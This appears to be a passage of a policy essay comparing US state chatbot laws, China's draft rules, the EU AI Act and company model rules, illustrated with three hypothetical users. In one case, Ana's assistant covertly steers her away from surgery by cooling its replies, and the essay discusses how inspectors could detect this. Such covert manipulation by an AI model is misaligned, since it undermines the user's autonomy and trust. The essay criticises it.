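Several American states have passed laws about particular kinds of chatbot. Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it banned AI systems from providing therapy. Licensed professionals there may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. Nevada passed a narrower law the same year, which bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental or behavioural health care.

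The Illinois law could affect Tom, who is addicted to nicotine, because it defines therapy broadly enough to include services that treat or improve someone's behavioural health. An assistant could probably suggest a running plan legally, but it probably couldn't offer to treat his addiction. The law makes no exception for a competent adult who understands what he is asking for. It does exempt self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, which gives a developer a reason to relabel its programme without making it safer.

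Utah's 2025 law regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. It requires them to label advertisements and limits how people's messages can be used to target advertisements at them. This partly meets motivational interviewing's rule against having a stake in the outcome. If Tom told such a chatbot about his cravings, a maker of nicotine patches could not simply pay to have its advertisement shown at that moment.

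Laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to remind users in some circumstances that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. An early version of the California bill would also have stopped chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Of these provisions, it dealt most directly with desire. Ana already knows that her assistant is an AI, so the required reminders would give her no new information.

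In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of humanlike AI from designing their services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them addicted. An American state that tried something similar might face a free speech challenge like the one Kaley Chiles brought against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, though courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

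### Tom, Leila and Ana under the rules

| Rules | Tom, who asks for new desires | Leila, who says she never wanted to study | Ana, whose assistant steers her in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Permits help; leaves open how firmly he can bind himself | Permits telling her about courses; forbids unwanted lectures | Forbids the steering; permits telling her the odds |
| Anthropic's constitution | Permits help by methods Claude could openly explain; leaves the rest to its judgment | Permits offering information; discourages moralising | Forbids the steering |
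| EU AI Act | Permits help unless it is likely to harm him significantly | Permits open information; forbids exploiting her situation if significant harm is likely | Forbids the steering only if significant harm is likely |
| US state laws on AI therapy and companions | Illinois forbids it if it amounts to therapy; elsewhere mostly open | Mostly leave it open | Mostly leave it open |

The companies' own rules protect Ana better than the law does, because they forbid the method whether or not it harms her. But a company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in October, and Ana can't fine it for breaking them. A legislature could fix this by banning secret attempts to change a person's aims, without requiring proof of harm. It would have to define such attempts narrowly enough that the ban didn't cover mere tact.

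Enforcing either kind of rule also requires someone to notice a breach. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national regulator, but Ana thinks she changed her own mind, so she sees nothing to complain about. The company that runs her assistant employs the people best placed to discover the steering. An outside inspector could also find it if given access to the assistant's instructions and enough conversations to see that its replies become less warm whenever someone like Ana mentions surgery.
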